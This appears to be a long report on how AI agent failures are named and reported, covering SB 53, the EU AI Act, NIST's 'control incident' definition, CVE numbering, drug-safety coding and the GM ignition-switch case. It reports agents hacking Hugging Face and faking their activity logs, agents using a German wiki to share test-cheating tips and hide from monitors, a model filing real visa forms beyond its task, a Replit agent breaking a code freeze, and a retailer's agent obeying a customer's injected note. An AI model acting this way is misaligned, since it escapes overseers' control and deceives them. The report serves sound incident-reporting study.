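At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the billion dollars the statute specifies. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the statute counts loss of control only when it causes bodily harm. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

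The fourth kind of event, deception, fits best, because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But SB 53 covers such deception only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude tests like OpenAI's. A lawyer could dispute that reading, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even if that argument succeeded, the state would have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

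OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but European law may not have required it to. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argued in August that the breach probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules. The main model in the breach was unreleased, while Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

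One possible reply to Küsters is that OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved and described only the other one as "pre-release", which suggests that Sol was already on sale. Another is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Agents that reach another company's servers are clearly operating outside the laboratory, although OpenAI had not planned a test there. California's official was answering a question about what the law required, and OpenAI may simply have been cautious in Europe, so the two responses do not contradict each other.

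OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the event an "incident" because a malfunctioning AI system led directly to a cyberattack on a company's infrastructure. An entry in a public monitor imposes no penalty on OpenAI and obliges nobody to act, so the monitor's editors can use a broad definition. A legislature that attaches penalties to a word has reason to define it narrowly. GovAI still wants the legal definitions widened to include near misses and events during training, evaluation and internal use.

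### The October 2026 definition of a "control incident"

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that covers much of what SB 53 leaves out. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), introduces the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. Such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that their operator has imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

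"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. According to a footnote, actions resulting from a hostile prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not treated as the primary cause of a control incident. By this test, the Hugging Face breach is a control incident. The Replit deletion very probably is too, because the agent broke an explicit freeze and no attacker was involved. EchoLeak is not one, and neither is the deletion at the furniture retailer, where the angry customer supplied the instruction. The retailer's machine-learning team might find this odd, because obeying a stranger's note is a fault that better training could reduce.

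The agencies use their new term, "control incident", when the AI system is the source of the trouble, and "cybersecurity incident" when a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an event that was only a control incident. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody had hacked anything, so a security team looking for a compromised system would have found none.

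The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Many of its recommendations carry the reference codes of NIST's existing cybersecurity framework, so a security team can match the advice to controls it already runs. The term "control incident" has not replaced broader terms, even at NIST. Two weeks later, the institute announced *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 people. In that report, "SI incidents" include attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

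### What a security report has to contain

Security staff also keep their own vocabulary because they need facts that other investigators don't need. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's policy site, makes this argument against using one common form for everything. Before publishing a flaw, a security team weighs the benefit of warning people against the risk of teaching attackers. To do this, it has to know how an attacker could cause the harm, how widely attackers already know the method, and which other products share the faulty component. The OECD's common reporting framework does not collect these facts.

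The post uses face recognition as an example. A system may consistently fail to recognise people with certain features as human. This harms them without any attacker, and asking about attackers would only distract from the people harmed. Other people may alter their features on purpose so that a home security camera running the same software does not detect them. The remedy then depends on how easy the disguise is and how many people have heard of it.

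The post proposes two remedies. One is to add fields to the common form, such as a classification of the vulnerability, that people would complete only for security incidents. The other is to mark security incidents on the common form and handle them in a parallel process. Extra fields keep all the facts about an event in one place. A parallel process protects secrets better, but somebody has to decide early which process an event belongs in, often before anyone knows the cause. The post therefore recommends a clear procedure for moving an event from "AI safety incident" to "AI security incident". The Hugging Face breach was first reported as an outside attack, which suggests that investigators also need a procedure for moving events in the other direction.

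### Evidence from a museum, a factory and a car maker

Sociologists and management researchers studied cooperation between professions long before AI agents existed. None of their evidence is about agents, but it helps explain why a shared dictionary might be less useful than its authors hope.

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence of how environments shape evolution. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of Californian nature, and trappers wanted to be paid. Grinnell gave them exact methods for preserving an animal and recording where and when they had caught it, but did not try to convert them to his theory. The labelled specimens were useful to everyone. Star and Griesemer call such things "boundary objects",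 which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all the groups to recognise. Their four types include standardized forms and repositories, such as the museum's collection.

An incident number on the retailer's four tickets would work much the same way. Trappers could give the museum a place and a date without holding any view on evolution, which suggests limiting incident forms to similar facts. A product manager could record which account the agent used and which text it read, but would need a theory to fill in a box marked "root cause". The study describes one museum that succeeded, with a determined director and a wealthy patron, so it doesn't show how often such arrangements fail.

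Bechky (2003), in *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, observed engineers, technicians and assemblers at a company that made equipment for the semiconductor industry. They misunderstood one another even when discussing the same machine. Engineers thought about it through drawings and assemblers through the physical parts, so the same words meant different things to them. More explanation in the engineers' terms helped only a little. Using something tangible often worked, such as going to the machine and pointing at the part. Technicians, who knew both the drawings and the hardware, could often translate between the other two groups.

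An agent has no physical part to point at, but a replay of its actions might serve the same purpose. If the retailer's four teams watched the agent read the customer's note and then issue the delete commands, they could probably agree on what had happened before they agreed on what to call it. This is a guess based on one factory. Bechky's companion article, *Object Lessons* (2003), gives another reason why specialist language lasts. Control of the drawings also supported the engineers' authority over the work. A security team that gave up the word "vulnerability" might likewise lose some of its say over who hears about a flaw and when.

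Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, describes three kinds of difference between groups, using the example of a shared engineering tool in early vehicle design. If only the wording differs, a common vocabulary is enough. If people attach different meanings to the same word, somebody has to translate. The hardest case is when interests conflict, because one group's solution creates problems for another, and the groups have to negotiate and change some of what they do. Carlile adds that people tend to rely on knowledge that served them well before, which becomes a handicap when the problem is new.

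Professions dealing with agent failures can differ in wording, meaning or interests. The retailer's "deleted" and "erasure" differ only in wording. "Incident" has different meanings in SB 53 and in the OECD's monitor, so somebody has to explain which one applies. A security team that wants a flaw kept quiet until it is repaired and a regulator who wants a report within 72 hours have conflicting interests, and they may understand each other perfectly.

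### Whether a milder name pays

A more cynical explanation is that companies choose mild names to reduce their liability. The possible penalties are large enough to make this plausible. A large developer that breaks SB 53 risks up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Since August 2026 the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and when is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. The Commission has tried to ease this concern by stating that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This evidence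 shows that companies have a motive to choose mild names, but not that they act on it.

The most relevant documented case is the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, using the wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and called it "misalignment". In a passage quoted by Willison, Reuters wrote that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had done so.

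OpenAI said it had not reported the event because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Common names may not bring repeated failures to light, because a company that recognises a repeat can treat the resemblance as a reason not to report it.

It is much less clear whether the word "misalignment" helped OpenAI. The Next Web notes that Europe has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, so in principle a company could gain time by avoiding the word "breach". But OpenAI filed a report about the wiki. The Commission has not said when it arrived, and nobody has explained which obligation it was meant to satisfy. The lack of demonstrated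 harm may have mattered more than the word "misalignment".

Other evidence points away from the cynical explanation. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "cyber incident" from the start, and that term is hardly a euphemism. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53. On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes six further cases. Axios covered them in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), but the title in the page's code said "misalignment incidents". Axios had no liability to limit, so at least some of the variation in names comes from ordinary editing.

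These cases show secrecy and a motive for mild language, but not that OpenAI chose a word to escape liability or that the word helped it do so. A better-documented example of a mild label with serious consequences comes from General Motors, where staff treated a dangerous ignition switch as a customer convenience issue.

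## How much can separate names delay recognition?

People choose different words for the same thing even when they have no legal duty to consider and nothing to hide. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied this because computer users had to type the right word to get what they wanted. It compared the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas where someone might use a computer, and in every area the chance that two people would prefer the same word was under 20%. Durusau's blog quotes a 1983 study by the same group that put the figure at 10 to 20%. At those rates, if one person files something under a single word and another looks it up under the first word that comes to mind, the search will fail at least four times in five.

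Incident reports contain many words, and a patient searcher will try more than one, so a 20% chance of agreement doesn't mean that 80% of related incidents stay hidden. But the result does suggest that separate professions are only part of the problem. If the furniture retailer merged its four teams, its staff would probably still give similar failures different titles.

### Waiting for five reports

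A simple model shows roughly how long the delay could be. Suppose many shops use the same cleanup agent, and reports of wrongly deleted records reach a shared archive at random, two a month on average. An analyst opens an investigation once five reports carry the same label. If everybody uses one label, the investigation opens after 2.5 months on average (five reports at two a month).

Now suppose that each reporter picks one of four labels with equal probability, and that nobody knows the labels are linked. The chance that the first five reports carry the same label is only 1 in 256. At worst, the first 16 reports split evenly, four to each label, and the 17th brings one label to five. The average number of reports needed is the sum of the chances that no label has reached five after zero reports, after one, after two and so on. After ten reports, for example, the chance is 69%. The sum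 is about 11.7 reports, or 5.9 months. On average, nearly seven more failures occur before the analyst starts work than with a single label.

A team that watches only its own label waits even longer. It sees one report every two months, so it needs ten months on average to collect five.

| Labels in use | Average number of reports until any label has five | Average months until any label has five | Average months until one given label has five |
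|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 5.9 | 10 |

The middle rows show the possible effect of a partial crosswalk. If the archive treated "erasure of personal data" and "deleted customer records" as the same label, three labels would remain and the analyst would start about a month sooner.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. For any given number of labels, the wait is longest when reports are split equally among them. If seven reporters in ten use the same label, that label reaches five reports in about 3.6 months, and the other three labels hardly affect the wait. Successive reports may also share a label, because a company that has the same failure repeatedly will tend to file it the same way each time, and this would shorten the wait too.

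The threshold of five is arbitrary. If two matching reports were enough, four labels would lengthen the wait only from one month to about 1.6 months. If the analyst needed hundreds, the wait would be almost four times as long as with one label. When people investigate after a single report, as Replit did after its agent deleted Lemkin's database, separate labels can't delay the start of the investigation, although they can still cause investigators to miss earlier cases. So the model applies best to failures that look serious only once several have accumulated, such as small leaks and near misses.

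Another assumption is that each failure gets only one label. At the retailer, however, all four teams opened a ticket for the same deletion. If every shop did this, each team would see every deletion under its own name and reach five in 2.5 months. The risk in a shared archive would then be overcounting, since four tickets about one deletion can look like four deletions. Kumar and colleagues merge multiple reports of one event in their registry for this reason.

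The analyst in the model also just counts labels. A real analyst who read the reports might notice after the second or third that they described the same failure, even if their titles differed.

### When a category is too broad

Every report in the model concerns the same failure, so merging labels can only help. Real categories also contain unrelated events, and their number varies by chance. If these events arrive independently at a steady average rate, the typical size of this variation (the standard deviation) is the square root of the expected number.

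Suppose the retailer's help desk has a category called "agent deleted live records" and expects one report a month in it. The monthly count typically varies by about one, so a month with six reports stands out. Chance alone would produce six or more in only about one month in 1,700, or once in 140 years. Now suppose the help desk files the same events under "data problem", where it expects 100 reports a month and the count typically varies by ten. The same five extra failures would bring the total to 105, which would not stand out because chance alone would produce at least that many reports in about one month in three.

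Merging two categories can make a new failure easier or harder to detect, depending on what else they contain. Suppose one category has four expected reports and four extra ones caused by a new failure. The excess is twice the typical variation, which could still be chance. If a second category has the same mixture, merging the two gives eight extra reports against eight expected, and the excess rises to 2.8 times the typical variation. But if the second category has 96 unrelated reports and none of the new failure, merging leaves four extra reports against a typical variation of ten, which is too few to stand out.

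A label as broad as "excessive agency" could easily obscure a rise in any one of the failures it covers.

### Single and grouped terms in drug safety

People who monitor the safety of medicines face the same trade-off. Patients and health professionals report suspected side effects, and experts look for signs that a drug is causing a particular reaction. In some countries they also use statistical methods to search the reports. Most of the databases that hold these reports use a common vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA).

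MedDRA first removes differences in wording. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, which describes work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of three patients whose complaints appear as "L hip pain", "painful right hip" and "hip pain w walking". Coders give all three the standard term "Pain in hip".

But too many standard terms can split a problem again. MedDRA has more than 80,000 terms, according to *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*. They include "Hepatitis infectious", "Hepatitis infectious mononucleosis" and "Hepatitis viral", and a drug's reports could be scattered among all three. The paper cites earlier research showing that analysts often need to group such terms to detect a problem. The FDA's office for new drugs has built its own groupings for reviewing drugs before they go on sale.

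This is good evidence that a shared vocabulary can still scatter related cases, but it doesn't measure how much time grouping them saves. A direct test would take reactions that we now know to be real and run the same detection method over the old reports twice, once with single terms and once with grouped terms. The difference between the dates of the first alarms would be the delay. Grouped terms could trigger the alarm later than single terms, because a group that includes unrelated reactions also raises the expected number of reports.

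The FDA's groupings are also for clinical trials, where researchers know how many people took the drug. Voluntary reports about drugs or AI agents don't come with such a reliable total.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In the General Motors case, the delay lasted about a decade. In 2002, a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that took less force to turn than the company's specification required. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This stopped the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and prevented the air bags from inflating in a crash. GM began recalling the cars only in February 2014. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths and 229 for injuries, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine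 NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He found that staff had known about the stalling almost from the start but treated it as a "customer convenience" issue (his report, quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*). They reasoned that drivers could still steer to the side of the road after the engine stopped.

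This label affected which rules applied. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that one of GM's internal messages was "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant". Because GM officially classed the stalls as an inconvenience, committees could consider cost, and from 2004 to 2006 they discussed possible fixes and rejected them as too expensive. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes a March 2005 presentation that listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that these cost considerations "would have been immaterial" if GM had categorized the problem properly, and that the decision not to call it a safety issue had directly reduced the urgency.

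GM also avoided the word "stall". In February 2005, it sent dealers a preliminary notice that mentioned the potential for a stall. The first draft of a later bulletin also used the word, but GM's product investigators removed it before the bulletin went out in December. The quality manager who wrote the draft told Valukas's team that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the cars. Others at GM confirmed that the word might attract the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

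The label was one of several causes of the decade-long delay. In testimony to the Senate, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas said that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt, the best known of the affected models, in 2004 and 2005 didn't understand that turning the key to "accessory" would disable the air bags. This misunderstanding led to the focus on cost and, in part, to the label "convenience". A different word would not by itself have taught the engineers how the air bags worked.

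In 2006, the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger one but kept the old part number, so one number now identified two different parts. Investigators spent years wondering why newer cars had so many fewer accidents when the switch was supposedly the same. The engineer told them that the switch had never changed. In 2013, an expert working for a lawyer suing GM compared an old switch with a new one and found the difference. GM then took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

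Valukas told a House hearing that staff had seen the stalls as "a convenience matter" until about 2009, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). The recall came about five years later. The label can therefore directly explain at most about half of the delay, and probably less, because the engineers' ignorance and the committees' slowness also contributed during the years it was in use.

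Some critics doubt that the label was an honest mistake. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected in a letter to Valukas that GM's management did consider stalling a safety defect. At least one employee thought so in October 2005. After a pothole switched off a Chevrolet Impala at 45 miles an hour, she emailed colleagues that this was "a serious safety problem" and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014. Valukas testified under oath that the investigation had found nobody who deliberately withheld what they believed to be safety information about the Cobalt. It is hard to believe that the people who avoided the word "stall" were completely innocent, but avoiding it doesn't prove that they knew how dangerous the switch was.

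### How the regulator filed the same defect

NHTSA had its own labels, and they were scattered in much the way the model describes. It requires manufacturers to send in reports that might indicate a defect and to give each one a code. The inspector general's auditors found that GM had filed descriptions of the ignition problem under several codes:

- March 2005, a Cobalt that stalled on a highway when the driver's knee hit the key holder: "Engine and Engine Cooling"
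- February 2007, a service bulletin about keys turning by accident: "Steering"
- May 2007, a Pontiac that switched off several times when the driver's knee hit the key ring: "Electrical"

GM coded a fatal Cobalt crash as involving none of the listed systems, although the attached police report mentioned both the ignition switch and the air bags. NHTSA's contractors also misfiled one driver's 2003 complaint, putting it under "Unknown or Other" and "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch".

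The codes were also too broad, with only 24 for vehicles that may have more than 15,000 components, or over 600 components per code on average. The Center for Auto Safety argued that such codes could reveal only the most obvious defects. NHTSA made this worse by not working out what its statistical tests would show if there were no defects. Without that baseline, its staff couldn't tell a real excess from ordinary variation. The same difficulty applies to the retailer's 105 "data problems".

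A coding scheme can evidently have categories that are too broad and still scatter related reports across them. NHTSA's codes mostly named parts of the car, but the reports shared an event, in which the engine stopped when something touched the key. A code for that event would have been narrower than "Electrical" and would still have grouped the reports together. Such a code is easier to think of after somebody has explained the defect.

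NHTSA staff told the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that some manufacturers referred to a "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the code for fire. More precise codes would not prevent this kind of wording and might encourage it.

Better codes also wouldn't have helped people who didn't take in what they were reading. In 2005, a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of a letter explaining that the slightest touch on the ignition could shut off the car and calling it a "safety/recall issue if there ever was one". In 2007, two NHTSA employees reviewed the police report on the fatal crash, and neither noted the link between the switch and the air bags. By 2014, a single employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day, deciding on each within seconds, and about 90% went no further.

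The Wisconsin state trooper who wrote the police report did make the connection. He found the switch in the "accessory" position after the crash, then searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalts that had switched off while moving. In three of them, the driver's leg had touched the key or the ignition. He could find these cases despite the scattered codes because he had examined the wreck and knew what to look for. A copy of his report was in GM's files by 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014.

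### The missing measurement for AI agents

No study appears to measure how long separate names delay the recognition of a recurring failure in AI agents. The model's 5.9 months and the decade at GM are not estimates for agents, because the first comes from invented rates and the second concerns a car part.

The existing archives are poorly suited to estimating the delay. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting to AI incident databases is voluntary and that reports usually omit sensitive material, such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This material could show that two differently named failures began with the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues built their registry from 487 public disclosures and warn that these are a selected set, with no count of the agents in use. Nobody can therefore use the registry to calculate how many reports of a given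 failure to expect in an ordinary month, or whether five more would be unusual. Reports might rise only because journalists had become more interested.

An experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could take a set of old incidents that experts agree had the same cause, mix them with unrelated ones, and show them to analysts in order of date. Half of the analysts would see the original titles and the other half a common label, with the rest of each report unchanged. The difference in how many reports each group needed before noticing the repetition would directly measure the delay caused by separate names. A third group, given a very broad label, would test for the opposite error of treating unrelated incidents as the same failure.

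## What did numbering vulnerabilities solve, and why did it fail for malware?

Computer security adopted common labels for its flaws in 1999. Before that, the companies that sold security tools each used their own names. For example, a well-known flaw in phf, a phone book program for web servers, let outsiders run commands on the server. Martin, Christey and Baker's *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* lists the names twelve leading organisations used for this flaw in 1998, and no two are identical. Cisco called it "HTTP–cgi-phf" and the security company ISS called it "http–cgi-phf", which differ only in their capitals. On the mailing list Bugtraq, it was "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". CERT, a centre that publishes security warnings, called it "CA-96.06.cgi_example_code".

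A search for "phf" would have found eight of the twelve names and missed the other four, including CERT's. This should have been an easy case, because all twelve organisations belonged to the same profession and were naming the same flaw.

### Tools that nobody could compare

MITRE, a non-profit that gives technical support to the US government, ran into the problem while protecting its own network. It used scanners, which check computers for known flaws, and intrusion detection systems, which watch for attacks. It had bought these tools from many vendors and wanted to combine their results.

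Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, explain why it was so laborious to match different organizations' records of the same flaw. A flaw discovered in 1991 let attackers get into NFS, a system for sharing files between computers, by guessing the codes that identify files. ISS's database listed it as "nfs-guess", and the CyberCop scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT had covered it along with other flaws in a warning titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Somebody had to read the descriptions, which could be long or vague, to find out that all three concerned the same flaw.

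MITRE also couldn't tell which tool was the most thorough. CyberCop ran 13 tests for NFS problems, ISS's database returned 20 entries on NFS, and a third database returned only four. All 13 of CyberCop's tests cited the same six CERT warnings. ISS's 20 entries could have been the same flaws split into more entries, so a buyer who chose the longer list might not have gotten broader coverage.

One solution would have been a crosswalk between every two databases, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks for *n* databases. If everybody matches their entries to one common list instead, *n* crosswalks are enough. The twelve organisations that had named phf would need 12 crosswalks instead of 66. A thirteenth organisation would add one crosswalk with the common list, or twelve without it.

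A common list saves much less work when there are few vocabularies. Two databases need only one direct crosswalk but would need two with a common list, and three databases need three either way. The furniture retailer's four teams would need four crosswalks instead of six. The saving is therefore a much stronger reason to adopt a common list across an industry than inside one company.

Comparing tools and databases through a common list can also lose precision, because entries don't always match exactly. Mann and Christey distinguish entries that are equal, entries that include others (CERT's warning included the guessing flaw and more), and entries that only overlap. If a scanner's test and a database entry both equal the same item on the list, they equal each other, but if both only overlap with it, they may have nothing in common. Mann and Christey accepted this loss because the alternative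 was a crosswalk for every pair, and in their experience nobody was working on that.

### A list before a classification

Several groups were already trying to classify vulnerabilities in 1999. Mann and Christey supported this research but did not expect a consensus soon, and thought it would be a mistake to wait for one. They proposed a list of known vulnerabilities with no particular structure.

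Mann and Christey's first analogy was chemistry. In 1787, Antoine Lavoisier and three colleagues listed the 33 elements then known. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which classifies the elements in rows and columns, appeared in 1869. Mann and Christey suggest that chemists could exchange findings during those 80 years because they had agreed on the list, and that this exchange laid the foundation for the table. The history shows that a list can be useful long before a good classification exists. It is harder to know from one example whether the list caused the classification, and Mann and Christey say only that one could argue it did.

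Their second analogy was bears. Zoologists once counted the grizzly, the Kodiak bear, the brown bear and the California golden bear as separate species, and now count them as one. So the first names will probably contain mistakes, and the people who use them have to agree on corrections. CVE later needed a procedure for making such corrections. When MITRE withdraws a number, it removes the description but keeps a record of what happened to the entry, because some software may still contain the old number.

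Vulnerability databases could also differ in their level of detail. Zoologists know whether a list covers families, species or subspecies, and so whether to look for "bear", "grizzly" or "Kodiak bear". The word "vulnerability" didn't specify a level. One database might have a single entry for all buffer overflows, and another might have an entry for each faulty version of each program. Mann and Christey chose a level in between, mainly because most existing tools already used it.

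CVE's designers wanted each entry to contain only a unique name and enough description to tell it from the others. Even the affected operating system seemed too contentious to include. MITRE had tried to record this for its own network, but listing every version and patch proved unworkable, and it gave up on precise information for the time being. After that, agreement across the whole industry seemed unlikely.

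CVE was therefore meant to be a "logical bridge" between databases "and nothing more". An intrusion detection company could still think of a vulnerability as a pattern of attack, and a scanner company as something to test for. Joseph Grinnell had a similar arrangement with his museum's trappers.

CVE's limited role also had a commercial reason. Many of the databases belonged to companies that sold them, and Martin and colleagues explain that limiting CVE kept it from competing with those companies. MITRE later declined users' requests to add risk levels and repair instructions, partly for this reason.

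### How a flaw got its number

In May 1999, MITRE assembled an editorial board from 12 companies and research organisations, and in September it published the first 321 CVE entries. Staff from competing vendors ran the CVE booth together at a security conference that year.

By 2002, MITRE added entries by first collecting reports from security companies, mailing lists and public warnings and converting them to a standard format. Software then compared each report with all the others and with the existing list. It gave more weight to rare words, since the name of an obscure product is a better clue that two reports match than a common word like "overflow". An analyst looked at the closest matches, usually ten, and grouped the reports that concerned the same flaw.

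In the next step, refinement, an analyst researched the group and decided whether the flaw was already on the list. This was the bottleneck, particularly for new analysts, because some flaws took a lot of background knowledge to understand. If the flaw was new, it got a candidate number such as CAN-1999-0067, and the board voted on it. Members could accept it, reject it, or ask for a small or large change. They could vote to accept if, for example, the software's maker had acknowledged the flaw or somebody they trusted had reproduced it. The editor then announced a provisional decision and allowed at least four business days for objections. If the candidate passed, the prefix of its number changed from CAN to CVE.

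Changing the prefix was a nuisance. Vendors had to update their databases whenever a candidate passed, and users who searched for the old number might not find the new one. An identifier works best if it leaves out anything that can change, such as whether the board has voted.

In return for data, MITRE sent each contributor a table linking its records to the new numbers and a list of newly numbered flaws that its records lacked. This saved contributors some of the work of matching their records to the numbers, and it probably helped persuade companies to take part when they had little reason to do unpaid work for a shared list.

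Numbering old flaws was much harder than numbering new ones. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave MITRE copies of their databases, with about 8,400 records in total. By the time of the progress report in 2002, these had fared as follows:

| What happened to the older records | Number |
|---|---|
| MITRE needed more information from the source, usually because of vague descriptions or missing references | 3,900 |
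| MITRE removed them as duplicates, or because they didn't meet its definition | 2,500 |
| MITRE set them aside for further study, many of them insecure settings instead of faulty code | 1,100 |
| MITRE used them as the basis for 563 new candidates | 900 |

Only about one record in nine had led to a new candidate. Nearly half were too poorly documented for anyone to be sure what they described, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to number several years of past AI agent incidents.

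MITRE also had to decide when two problems counted as one. Under its rules, analysts gave separate numbers to flaws of different types in the same program, and to flaws of the same type if one appeared in a version that the other did not. They gave one number to flaws of the same type in the same version. These rules went through a year and a half of revisions before they settled in early 2001. They also required a little of the classification that Mann and Christey had wanted to postpone, because analysts had to decide what type each flaw was before they could separate flaws by type. Anyone who numbered the flaws behind the retailer's deletion might face the same decision.

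### Early doubts, and what the numbers were good for

A month after CVE launched, Marcus Ranum of the security company NFR wrote on a mailing list that he probably wouldn't have his team rewrite its alerts to use it unless there was huge demand. NFR would first have had to add more than 500 items to the CVE list. He found CVE "too basic" and expected other vendors to wait and see. Doty (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, replied on behalf of ISS, which had supplied data for the first version. ISS's customers liked to sort flaws by risk or by operating system, and CVE had no structure for that. But Doty thought a common tag was "a pretty decent win" and that being able to search by it would be a huge one. ISS was already adding CVE to its scanner.

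Both men wanted a classification, and Doty's reply fairly describes what an identifier offers without one. If an intrusion detection system reports an attack and gives the CVE number of the flaw involved, a security team can look for that number in its latest scan to see whether any of its computers have the flaw, then use the same number to find the maker's fix. No one has to work out whether "nfs-guess" and "NFS file handle guessing check" are the same thing.

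Vendors adopted CVE quickly enough to suggest that they found it useful. In October 1999, they intended to make 15 products compatible with it, and by May 2002 the number had risen to 81. These are MITRE's figures about its own project, and they measure use, not whether anyone repaired flaws sooner.

### A hundred thousand numbers in a year

CVE grew far beyond what a voting board could have handled. By 2002, MITRE was giving blocks of numbers to large software makers and neutral intermediaries, which could assign them without telling MITRE about the flaws. This spread the work and allowed a flaw to have a number before the public heard of it, so the first announcement, news report and scanner update could all use the same number.

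The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by November 13, 2026 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Another counter, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, an international forum of security response teams had expected about 66,000 for the full year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, showed 57,883 after eight months. If its count is roughly comparable to the other two, about two-fifths of the year's CVEs so far arrived in the next ten weeks or so.

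VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Zero Day Clock urges caution when comparing years because allowing more organisations to issue vulnerability numbers has also raised the totals.

Numbering has kept up with this growth, but the work of describing each vulnerability has not. NIST's National Vulnerability Database "enriches" CVE records by adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. At that rate they could handle fewer than half of 2026's records. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March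 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Since April 15, 2026, NIST has enriched only the records it considers most important. It still lists the others, but labels them "lowest priority", and it has moved most of its old backlog into a "not scheduled" category. The Hacker News (2026) reports that users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the number has already provided one. Records would therefore usually not show a disagreement like the one between Microsoft and NIST over EchoLeak, because they would contain only one score.

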